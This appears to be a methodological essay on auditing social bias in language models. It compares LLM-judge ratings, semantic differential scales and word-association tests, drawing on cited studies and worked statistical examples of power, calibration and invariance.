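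The model's errors were smaller than the reference method's, which is desirable in a judge, although Vera Pichardo's term for this, "compression", suggests a fault. The model gave exactly the intended rating 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference method. Mean squared error, which combines the variance with the average error, was 0.27 for the model and 0.88 for the reference method. The effect was not specific to self-rating. When GPT-4o rated Claude's answers, its errors had a variance of 0.23 and it was right 75% of the time.

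The more serious problem was that the model tended to rate answers too low. Its ratings were 0.23 too low on average and 0.66 too low for answers meant to express a 2, but nearly right at the ends of the scale. Such errors do not cancel out when two groups' texts fall at different points on the scale. If one group's letters mostly deserved a 2 and the other's a 5, the model would exaggerate the gap. But no people rated the generated answers, so the model may instead have written answers that were harsher than a 2.

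### Wording, pole order and context

Kriegmair and Wulff cite earlier studies in which models' personality scores changed substantially with the prompt template, the order of the options and the type of scale. An average or a total can hide such changes. Vera Pichardo had Claude rate 69 human-written survey answers with two prompts, one with general scale labels and one with labels that matched the question. Claude rated 60 answers correctly with each prompt, but the ones it got wrong were different.

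The effect of pole order is easy to check. Suppose a judge rates a letter +1.4 on potency when *strong* is on the right and +0.6 when *strong* is on the left. The best estimate of the letter's potency is the average, +1.0, and the judge's bias toward the right is half the difference, 0.4. Randomising the order across letters also removes this bias on average, but running both orders on every letter shows how large it is.

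The surrounding text is harder to control. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five open models fill gaps in sentences with a masculine or feminine pronoun. In one sentence, a mechanic tells a customer that the mechanic has finished a repair, and the model chooses "he" or "she" for the mechanic. In some trials, a preceding sentence used "his" or "her" for the customer, which gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

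When the sentences stood alone, the pronoun choices of four of the five models correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role is. The extra sentence weakened or removed these correlations. Only Llama's stayed significant, and only after a masculine pronoun. In most models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. Even without the extra sentence, the order in which the prompt listed the two pronouns generally predicted the answer better than the stereotype did.

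If the models had simply tended to repeat the last pronoun, an auditor could estimate that tendency and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues tested whether the context merely shifted each model's otherwise stable probabilities for a sentence. For 19 to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, it did not. That share also depended on the order of the options. For OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, the share was more than a quarter when the masculine pronoun came first, but only 3% when the feminine one did.

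The models chose pronouns, so the results do not show that a judge's potency ratings would change in the same way. The models had at most about 20 billion parameters, and the experiment included no people, who may also be influenced by a nearby pronoun. The possibility still matters for recommendation letters because they mention managers, clients and predecessors. Hiding the candidate's gender may not be enough if one letter mentions "her manager" and the other "his manager". The auditor can replace every pronoun in the letters with a neutral one, or test a sample of letters with those pronouns swapped.

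### Should a model take a test made for people?

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to giving AI systems human psychological tests and treating the results as measures of human traits. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean it was dead.

Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. They choose questions for a particular population, collect answers from a sample of it, and use factor analysis to find out how each question relates to the trait. In the simplest case,

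X(i) = α(i) + λ(i)·ξ + ε(i)

where X is the answer to question *i*, ξ is the person's true level of the trait, α is the question's baseline, λ is its loading and ε is noise. The score has its intended meaning only if these values also hold for whoever takes the test. Psychologists call this measurement invariance: people with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. A language model is not a member of the population used to estimate α and λ, and the trait itself may not exist in a model.

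A model's average scores can be close to human averages even when it ignores the questions. Sühr and colleagues note that personality tests reverse the wording of some questions, so a model that always picks the same answer ends up near the middle, where human averages also tend to be. The semantic differential has the same weakness when software switches the ends of the scales. A judge that always marks the second box from the left rates a letter +2 on a strong–weak scale in one order and −2 in the other. The average is 0, which looks like a neutral judgement even though the judge ignored the letter's content.

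The argument is most convincing when a researcher asks a model how strong or good it finds *immigrants* and presents the answer as the model's feeling. Osgood's scales measure an affective reaction, and nobody has shown that a model has one. But a judge model in an audit only has to predict how people would rate a text. It does not need feelings for that, any more than a norm lexicon does. The auditor can check its predictions by collecting human ratings of the same texts.

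Invariance remains a useful test for a judge, with ξ now standing for the average human rating of the letter. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that each point of human potency adds only half a point to the judge's score. A human gap of 0.9 between two groups' letters will then appear as 0.45, which is too small but in the right direction. An unequal baseline is worse because it can create a gap. If α is 0.3 lower for letters written in a dialect, the judge's scores will show a potency gap where readers see none. The auditor should estimate α and λ separately for each group's letters, because a high overall correlation with human ratings could hide the difference.

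Sühr and colleagues defend using benchmarks to rank models, as long as nobody reads the scores as human traits. They also point out that researchers have not agreed whether a model is statistically an individual, a population or something else. Counting a model used as a rater as one individual is the cautious choice, because it avoids treating a thousand ratings from the same model as if they came from a thousand raters.

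### Do models write what they rate?

Asking a model to rate a group is much quicker than collecting and scoring stories the model writes, but the two methods can give different results. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared them using about 650,000 short stories that 23 recent models wrote in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Three other models inferred the character's remaining traits from the story, including age, religion and profession.

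The researchers looked for traits that turned up together unusually often, using a ratio called the lift:

lift = P(trait b, given trait a) / P(trait b)

A lift of 2 means that trait *b* is twice as common among characters with trait *a* as among characters in general. The researchers kept the statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, which gave 1,580 associations. About eight people, from a group of 247 in the UK, rated each association from 1 to 5 on how far it reinforced a harmful stereotype. The same 23 models answered the same question.

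All 23 models wrote associations that the human panel rated as harmful, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All of them put nonbinary characters disproportionately in the arts, and ten made high-income characters disproportionately Jewish. Human and model ratings of harm correlated at 0.62, but Le Jeune and colleagues report that every model produced associations it rated as harmful itself. A model's harm rating for a stereotype, whether low or high, would therefore have been poor evidence that its stories avoided that stereotype.

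The contradiction makes some sense because the raters judged a pattern across thousands of stories, while a model writes one story at a time. A single story about a nonbinary painter is harmless and doesn't reveal the pattern.

The models also used the top harm score about a third as often as people did. They rated stereotypes about income, education, age, religion and immigration as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. The models agreed with one another about whether an association was harmful slightly more often than they agreed with people (80% against 77%). A panel of models would therefore have underrated the harm of some stereotypes even while its members largely agreed. The human panel is also an imperfect standard, since British raters may miss what is offensive in Hindi or Arabic.

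The gap between rating and writing also appears with abstract nouns. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models list properties of 293 abstract nouns, such as *justice*. They sorted the properties into four types and compared how often each type came up for each word in the models' lists and in people's. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. The models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. When the same models rated 751 nouns on given dimensions, including emotion and morality, the best correlation rose to 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.89. A model can thus give a sensible rating for a feeling that it seldom mentions unprompted, which makes it risky to infer the tone of its writing from its ratings.

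Ostrow and Lopez found a subtler mismatch when their three models wrote stories and descriptions. The percentages of warmth and competence words differed less clearly between groups than the survey ratings had, but the content was much starker. Villagers condemned a bisexual character as a threat to their morals, and "whispers and sideways glances" followed a nonbinary one. Word counts are poorly suited to such stories because the hostile words describe what others do to the character. The character may come across as good but powerless, which readers could record on separate evaluation and potency scales.

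Other work is more favourable to asking models directly. Nicolas and Caliskan (2025), in *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, asked four models to list characteristics of 87 social groups and found that the answers predicted the models' stories about those groups. Their method may explain part of the difference, because listing traits freely is more like writing than choosing a number is. In both listing and writing, the model has to select what to mention.

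Their earlier preprint, *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, suggests which parts of such lists to trust. The models' lists closely matched people's in how often they mentioned each kind of trait (correlations of .94 to .96), but less closely in direction, meaning whether a group was high or low on the trait (.56 to .60 across eight dimensions). For example, people mostly described groups as ordinary, while the models mostly described them as unusual. ChatGPT and Mixtral, which were trained to behave as chatbots, listed traits that were positive on average. Llama 3, tested without that training, listed traits that were about neutral on average. The traits a model lists may therefore be a reasonable guide to the subjects that come up in its stories, but a weaker guide to how favourable the stories will be.

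### Evidence that model ratings can work

Despite these faults, model ratings are often useful predictors of human ones. On the 69 human-written survey answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human-assigned rating 87% of the time and was never off by more than one point. Averaging repeated answers also helps, as long as they aren't counted as extra raters. Kriegmair and Wulff compared the average of five randomly sampled answers with the single answer a model gives with randomness turned off. The average correlated better with human ratings for all ten models and on all 14 scales, though the mean improvement was only 0.032.

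Published word ratings were probably in the models' training data, so a model could be recalling them. *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (Zhao, 2026) avoids most of this problem by using invented words. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated 8,714 of them on nine scales. The words came in pairs that differed in one letter, such as *brev* and *brov*. The scales included pleasantness, size and speed, which are close to evaluation, potency and activity.

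Zhao then had people choose which word in a pair sounded bigger, faster or more pleasant. On 54 pairs, 93 English speakers chose the word the models predicted 85.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This overstates the general agreement, because Zhao had picked pairs for which the models' ratings differed strongly and consistently. In a second experiment, 688 people judged pairs covering all 220 letter contrasts, and agreement fell to 65.7%. People still agreed with the models more often than chance on eight of the nine scales, the exception being temperature. Listeners in five languages, who heard the words without seeing them, agreed with the predictions 68.4% of the time on randomly drawn contrasts.

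The models may have learned from published research on the links between sound and meaning, but they could not have learned a rating for *brov* from a norm lexicon. So they can predict some faint human reactions to words that nobody has rated. Their failure on the temperature scale shows why an auditor should check each scale separately, even when a judge does well on the others.

### Which safeguards repair which fault?

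No single precaution deals with all these problems, and several of the popular ones do less than they seem to.

| Fault | Safeguard | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Counting repeated answers as separate raters | Average the answers for each text, and compare groups across prompts | The judge's own deviations |
| One judge's deviations | Use models from several companies and report each one's scores | Errors the models share |
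| An offset or a narrow range of scores | Compare groups rated by the same judge, and calibrate against human ratings | Errors that differ between groups |
| Sensitivity to pole order and wording | Run both orders and several wordings on every text | Sensitivity to the rest of the text |
| Influence from other people's pronouns | Make all pronouns neutral, or swap them in a sample | Less obvious clues |
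| Self-rating | Use a judge from another company | Most of the error, in Vera Pichardo's test |
| Differences between rating and writing | Score text the model has written, without asking its opinion of the group | Dependence on the choice of prompts |

Only human ratings can reveal errors that all the models share or that affect one group's texts more than another's. The auditor does not need people to read everything. They can rate a random sample of each group's letters, and the auditor can use the sample to correct the judge's result for the whole set:

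corrected gap = judge's gap + (human gap − judge's gap, both in the sample)

Suppose a judge model rates 400 letters and scores group B's 0.60 lower on potency. People rate 50 letters from each group, and in that sample their gap is 0.25 larger than the judge's, so the corrected gap is −0.85. If the difference between human and judge ratings varies from letter to letter with a standard deviation of 0.8, the correction has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8²/50) = 0.16. If the judge's own gap has a standard error of 0.10, the corrected gap has a standard error of roughly 0.19. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 100 human-rated letters, so an auditor with money left over should buy more human ratings before more judge ratings.

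## Does the semantic differential find bias that word-association tests miss?

No study has scored the same generated text with a full semantic differential and compared the results with a matched word-association test. The evidence consists of arithmetic and partial comparisons. The answer also depends on whether "more sensitive" means detecting smaller differences from the same number of texts, detecting kinds of difference that the other method doesn't measure, or still detecting bias in a model that has learned in training to sound even-handed.

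### Smaller differences from the same letters

Suppose an auditor has matched pairs of letters, one for a person in group A and one for a person in group B. A judge could rate each person from weak to strong, and the auditor would take the difference between the two ratings. Or the judge could pick the person who sounds stronger, a two-way choice like the one in the LLM Word Association Test, where a model has to assign every word to one of two names.

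Suppose the rating differences vary normally around an average gap δ, with a standard deviation of σ. After n pairs, the average is about √n × δ/σ standard errors from zero. With the two-way choice and a small gap, the judge picks A's person with a probability of about

½ + δ / (σ√(2π))

and each choice has a standard deviation of about ½. The preference for A is then

√n × √(2/π) × δ/σ

standard errors from an even split. The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on the square of this figure, so the two-way choice keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor needs about 196 pairs with ratings and 310 with choices.

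That is the best case for ratings, because it assumes that the judge can express any difference, however small. Real scales have few points, and models often use only some of them, as in Ostrow and Lopez's study. If the difference between two ratings can take only a few values, the ratings keep at most these shares of the information:

| Values the difference can take | Information kept |
|---|---|
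| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 7 | 96% |

The judge reaches these shares only if it spreads its ratings well across the scale. If it gives both letters the same rating 90% of the time and otherwise separates them by one point, its share is only about 43%. Ratings become less informative than two-way choices once the judge ties more than about 80% of pairs.

Tied ratings can also hide a small, consistent preference. If a judge always finds B's person slightly weaker than A's but rates both +2, the ratings show no gap, yet the judge picks A every time when forced to choose. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) cites research in which forced choices separated models more sharply than rating scales, though it adds that the literature is divided. Forced choices also don't show how large a difference is.

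Graded ratings are not automatically more sensitive than two-way choices. Averaging three or four scales for each dimension helps, because letters that tie on one scale may differ on another. The advantage of graded ratings over two-way choices doesn't extend to the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses exact cosines and loses nothing to rounding.

### The cost of testing three dimensions

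Testing evaluation, potency and activity together gives chance three opportunities to produce a gap, so the auditor has to demand stronger evidence. If the errors on the three dimensions are independent, the joint test adds up the squared gaps:

T = n(δ_E² + δ_P² + δ_A²)

where each δ is a gap in standard deviations. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true gaps have to make this sum about 10.9. A test of evaluation alone needs 7.85. If the whole difference lies on evaluation, the joint test therefore needs 10.9/7.85, or about 1.4 times, as many pairs.

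The auditor could also run three separate tests and divide the 5% false-alarm rate among them. The table compares the options for a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, assuming the ratings are fine-grained enough to avoid rounding losses.

| Method | Gap on evaluation only | Gap on potency only | Gap on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice between good and bad | 310 pairs | Misses it | 310 pairs |
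| Evaluation ratings | 196 | Misses it | 196 |
| Ratings on three dimensions, one joint test | 273 | 273 | 91 |
| Ratings on three dimensions, three separate tests | 262 | 262 | 119 |

Even in its worst case, the joint test needs fewer pairs than the two-way choice. It also needs fewer pairs than a test of evaluation ratings alone when evaluation accounts for less than about 72% of the squared distance between the groups. In the earlier letter example, evaluation accounted for 1%.

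These figures include only the number of letters, not the judge's work, which triples with three dimensions. The last column is also optimistic, because a judge who likes a letter may rate it higher on every scale. The three ratings would then partly repeat one another and add less evidence than three independent ones.

### A group described as kind but weak

The stronger argument for the semantic differential is that it measures kinds of difference that a good–bad test leaves out. Suppose a model's letters for older applicants average 1.8 on evaluation, −0.4 on potency and −0.3 on activity, while its letters for younger applicants average 1.5, 1.2 and 0.6. A test with pleasant and unpleasant words would show, at most, a slight preference for the older applicants. It would miss the 1.6-point gap in potency, which makes the older applicants sound weaker.

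Data in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) show how such differences can cancel out. The researchers had ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5 Turbo) list 50 characteristics for each of 1,366 terms covering 87 social groups, which they scored with dictionaries for warmth and competence from −1 to 1. ChatGPT also rated how positively American society views each group, from 1 to 5. In a regression, each extra point of warmth added 0.407 to that rating, and each point of competence added 0.193.

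With those weights, a group that is 0.4 warmer and 0.8 less competent than another gets almost the same rating:

0.4 × 0.407 − 0.8 × 0.193 ≈ 0.01

This example illustrates how an overall good–bad rating can hide two sizeable differences. It isn't a reliable prediction for any particular group, because warmth and competence together accounted for only 14% of the variance in the ratings.

Word-association tests can also measure potency and activity, and Nicolas and Caliskan mention earlier research that did so for gender. The semantic differential has the advantage of including both dimensions by default.

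### When sentiment hardly differs

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* reports on texts that differed more in content than in sentiment. Four models from 2024 wrote 200-word descriptions of people and gave each person an occupation, a religion, a political affiliation, a social class and a sexual orientation. The prompt either stated the person's group, as in "a Hispanic man", or gave only a name.

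When the prompts gave only names, the study found few notable differences in sentiment between groups, but the descriptions gave people in different groups quite different lives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 95% of the men as engineers but only 22% of the women. There were also sharp contrasts when the prompts stated the group. GPT-4o mini described 92% of Asian people as software engineers and 64% of Black people as community organisers.

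Ratings of potency and activity might reveal some of this, because job titles carry connotations of both, but the study didn't include any. Other differences have little to do with connotation. All four models made at least 72% of people with typically white names Jewish, probably because the names were those most specific to white babies in New York. When the prompt used the word "white" instead, GPT-4o mini made everyone Christian. A semantic differential would not record a person's religion, so an auditor would have to count it separately.

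The sentiment scores also differ more by gender than the study's summary suggests. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o mini's descriptions had a median score of 0.11 for men's names and 0.14 for women's. The gap of 0.03 is small relative to the scale, but it is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, because the standard deviation within each group was only 0.04. With 500 texts per group, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The sentiment test appears to fail partly because the gap is judged against the length of the scale instead of how much the texts vary.

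With only names in the prompt, GPT-4o mini described 99.8% of the men and all of the women as liberal. Both rates are far above the share of liberals in the American population. This is one of the study's largest effects, but a comparison between groups would have missed it because the two rates are nearly the same. The study measures it separately, as deviation bias, by comparing the model's output with survey data. A semantic differential or a word-association test would need a similar outside standard to detect it.

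### How often a dimension comes up

A bipolar scale records where a text falls between two poles but not how much of the text is about the dimension being measured. Nicolas and Caliskan call the position *direction* and the amount *representativeness*. If ChatGPT lists ten characteristics for a group and four concern competence, the representativeness of competence is 0.4, whether those four are words like *smart* and *educated* or words like *stupid* and *lazy*. Direction depends on which kind of word it lists.

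Direction and representativeness were largely separate. Across the group terms, a curve based on direction explained only 5% of the variance in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence. In SBERT, an embedding model, it explained 4% and 3%. It explained more for ChatGPT when the prompts used surnames instead of group terms, at 37% for warmth and 27% for competence.

| Surnames in ChatGPT | Direction of competence | Share of characteristics about competence |
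|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.93 | 31% |
| White | 0.88 | 43% |

The difference in direction is not significant, and both scores are near the top of the scale. The difference in the second column is significant and amounts to about six characteristics in a list of 50. An auditor with only competence ratings could easily conclude that ChatGPT treated the two sets of surnames alike.

Some of the other examples are weaker. ChatGPT's words for women were more often about warmth than its words for men, a gap in representativeness of 1.40 standard deviations. The gap in direction was 1.00 standard deviations and just missed significance. These gaps are too similar to show that the bias lies in representativeness alone. The contrast between blue-collar and white-collar workers is more convincing, because their competence scores differed by 0.65 standard deviations on direction but by 3.57 on representativeness.

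A dimension's direction also matters more when the dimension comes up often. Whether the words in a group's list described high or low competence significantly predicted ChatGPT's overall rating of the group when the list had many competence words, but not when it had few. A letter that mentions someone's strength once may therefore leave a weaker impression than one that mentions it in every paragraph, even if a reader would call both people strong.

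Human readers' ratings may still reflect some of what a letter leaves out. If a letter says nothing about strength, readers may mark the middle of the strong–weak scale, which moves the group's average toward 0. But a letter that balances strong moments with weak ones can get the same mark, which is another reason to count how often each group's letters mention strength.

Word vectors can reveal this difference if a researcher reports more than the usual score. Suppose one group has average cosines of 0.30 with strong words and 0.20 with weak ones, and another has 0.12 and 0.02. The gap between strong and weak is 0.10 for both groups, so WEAT finds no difference between them. But the averages of each pair are 0.25 and 0.07, which suggests that the whole subject of strength is closer to the first group. Wolfe and colleagues' multilevel test provides the cosines needed for this comparison,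 although low cosines may only mean that a name is rare.

### Models that have learned to sound even-handed

Direct questions about bias now reveal little about many models. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten fairly recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one test, BiasAsker, models had to compare groups, and the median model answered "equal" 98% of the time, though Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45% of the time. On BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions about people from different groups, most answers were "unknown".

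A word-association test can reveal bias that a model doesn't show when asked directly. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found that seven models showed no bias in response to direct questions, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender" when sorting a list. Asking a model to rate transgender people from bad to good on a semantic differential is another direct question, and the model can choose the midpoint. Having readers rate the model's letters avoids this problem, because the model isn't shown the scales while it is writing.

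Word-association tests are also vulnerable to training. Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the LLM Word Association Test on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. With reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. A score of 1 means the model always followed the stereotype.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
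|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The Claude row compares Opus 4.1 with reasoning off and on. Reasoning had no such effect on word associations unrelated to social groups, which fits the idea that it brings in values the models learned in training. Apsel and Jones leave open whether reasoning also reduces bias in ordinary writing or only helps a model recognise a familiar kind of test.

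Their experiment with non-social words is a rare case in which the same models took both a rating test and an association test. It used four words that tend to appear near positive words, such as *restore*, and four that tend to appear near negative ones, such as *cause*. People rate both sets as neutral. The models' positivity ratings did not differ significantly between the sets, but the association test found a clear difference.

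The difference between the two tests' results mostly reflects how much more data the association test had, so it is weak evidence that association tests are more sensitive than ratings. The rating test had only four words on each side, which means the sets would have to differ by about 1.7 standard deviations to reach significance. The reported results correspond to gaps of 0.8 to 2.0 standard deviations, so the ratings may well have contained the same pattern. The association test had 200 runs, though they all reused the same eight words.

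Forcing a choice can reverse the apparent direction of bias. Guey and colleagues gave models equally qualified job candidates and no option to decline. The models mostly chose women, and they chose working-class candidates in 273 of 278 decisions. When writing freely, the same models still tended to follow gender stereotypes. An auditor who used only the hiring test might conclude that the models were biased against men and never look for the stereotypes in their writing.

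### The Straattaal study

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* comes closest to comparing the two methods directly. Straattaal, the urban variety of Dutch, has many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and English, such as *doekoe* ("money"). The researchers gave 83 Dutch people an Implicit Association Test that paired Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names such as Mohamed and Martijn. The same people also rated each variety and its speakers on six bipolar scales from 0 to 100.

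Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, took the LLM Word Association Test in place of the reaction-time test. They assigned 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents either to a name suggesting a migration background or to one that did not. They also answered the same six rating questions. Some prompts included an instruction to respond as a Straattaal user, some included an instruction to respond as a non-user, and the rest included neither.

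People and models both linked Straattaal with a migration background. People averaged 0.99 on the reaction-time test, which runs from −2 to 2. The models' scores on the word-association test, which has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3 30B to 0.87 for Claude. These scores correlated at 0.58 with the ratings for migration background. The corresponding correlation for people was only 0.19 and not significant.

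The 0.58 correlation is uncertain because it seems to rest on 21 points, from seven models given three kinds of instruction each, and points from the same model are not independent. The correlation was higher when the prompts named the language varieties and ethnic groups, although the paper gives it as 0.67 in one place and 0.73 in another.

The good–bad results look very different for people and models. People rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than standard Dutch, whereas the seven models' average gap was 9.8. But the models' figure includes the prompts that told them to answer as Straattaal users, and those prompts reversed the gap. The study reports that, compared with no instruction, answering as a user lowered the gap by 56.3 points and answering as a non-user raised it by 11.8. If each type of prompt supplied a third of the answers, and g is the gap without an instruction,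 then

[(g − 56.3) + g + (g + 11.8)] / 3 = 9.8

g = 9.8 + 44.5/3 ≈ 25

The models' gap was therefore a little over half the human one. This assumes that each of the three prompt types supplied a third of the answers, which is uncertain because many answers were missing. Judging from the published statistics, some models had fewer than 60 usable comparisons on this scale, out of a possible 120. If the user prompts supplied between 25% and 40% of the answers, and the other two types split the rest evenly, the gap would be between 19 and 29.

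In the same calculation for the other scales, positive numbers mean the ratings followed the stereotype of Straattaal speakers as young, male, urban, lower-class and from a migrant background.

| Scale | People | Models, all prompts | Models without an instruction (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative–positive | 44 | 10 | 25 |
| Migration background | 45 | 29 | 32 |
| Social class | 36 | 38 | 42 |
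| Age | 42 | 15 | 17 |
| Gender | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| Urban region | 29 | 13 | 4 |

The models were milder than people on five of the six scales, including the harmless question of where speakers live, and harsher only on social class. The good–bad scale didn't stand out, which is evidence against the idea that training only taught the models to avoid calling a variety bad. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. Qwen3 30B, for example, went against the stereotype on five scales.

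A researcher who had the models role-play Straattaal users and non-users to represent the two groups would have overstated their disagreement about threefold. Among the human participants, users and non-users differed by 21 points on the good–bad scale, while the models' answers in the two roles differed by 68.

Only the negative–positive scale measures one of Osgood's dimensions, evaluation, and no scale measures potency or activity. The other scales mostly concern who speaks Straattaal. The word-association test also concerns migration background, so nothing in it corresponds directly to the negative–positive ratings. The study shows that the two methods overlap when they address the same association, but not that either is more sensitive.

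The models' overall averages show the same pattern. Across the seven models, word-association scores have a rank correlation of 0.82 with migration ratings but −0.04 with good–bad ratings. Both figures are rough with so few models, but a strong association between Straattaal and migrants evidently did not predict how favourably a model rated Straattaal.

The researchers also had 40 other people take the models' version of the word-association test. In 100 of 160 attempts, they assigned every word according to the stereotype, which suggests they had worked out the categories and were sorting deliberately. The test is indirect because it doesn't ask for an opinion, but a person can still tell what it measures. A model may be able to as well, which would help explain why reasoning lowers some scores.

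### Do bias tests rank models in the same order?

Established bias tests can rank the same models differently, so a disagreement between a semantic differential and a word-association test would not necessarily mean that one of them was faulty. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models using BBQ questions, a judge model's scores, and differences in the sentiment of generated text. The judge and sentiment methods used the same nationalities and about the same number of prompts. On nationality bias, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment. On gender, Flan-T5 XL came first with the judge and last on sentiment.

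Some of the disagreement came from faults in the methods. BBQ penalised Llama for cautious answers such as "Not answerable". The judge gave a better score to a blunt answer about why men are obsessed with sport ("They are competitive") than to a longer one that mentioned social and historical causes. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models being ranked.

Guey and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Eight of their ten tests detected gender bias related to occupations, but when those eight tests ranked nine models, the rankings agreed no better than chance. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, was 0.07. It is 1 when every test gives the same ranking and averages about 0.12 when eight tests rank at random. With so few models, the study could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

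The tests may rank the models differently because they measure different things, or because each test is too noisy to rank such similar models. To separate these explanations, Guey and colleagues added six weaker models. Several tests became more reliable, but their rankings still did not agree. The researchers take this as better support for the first explanation.

The reliability figures leave more room for noise than that suggests. Two tests that measure exactly the same thing can be expected to correlate at no more than

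√(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is how well the ranking from one set of questions would match the ranking from a new set. With the weaker models included, two of the tests still had reliabilities of only 0.22 and 0.13, which limits their expected correlation to 0.17. The most reliable test reached 0.71, but paired with the test at 0.22 it could be expected to correlate at no more than 0.40. These tests would have disagreed a good deal even if they had all measured the same bias.

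None of the ten was a semantic differential or a word-association test, but the same limit would apply to a comparison between those two. An auditor can interpret a disagreement between them only if each method gives much the same ranking when repeated with new prompts, and if the word lists and rating scales cover the same dimension. A pleasant–unpleasant word test and a potency rating, for example, could both be accurate and still rank the models differently.
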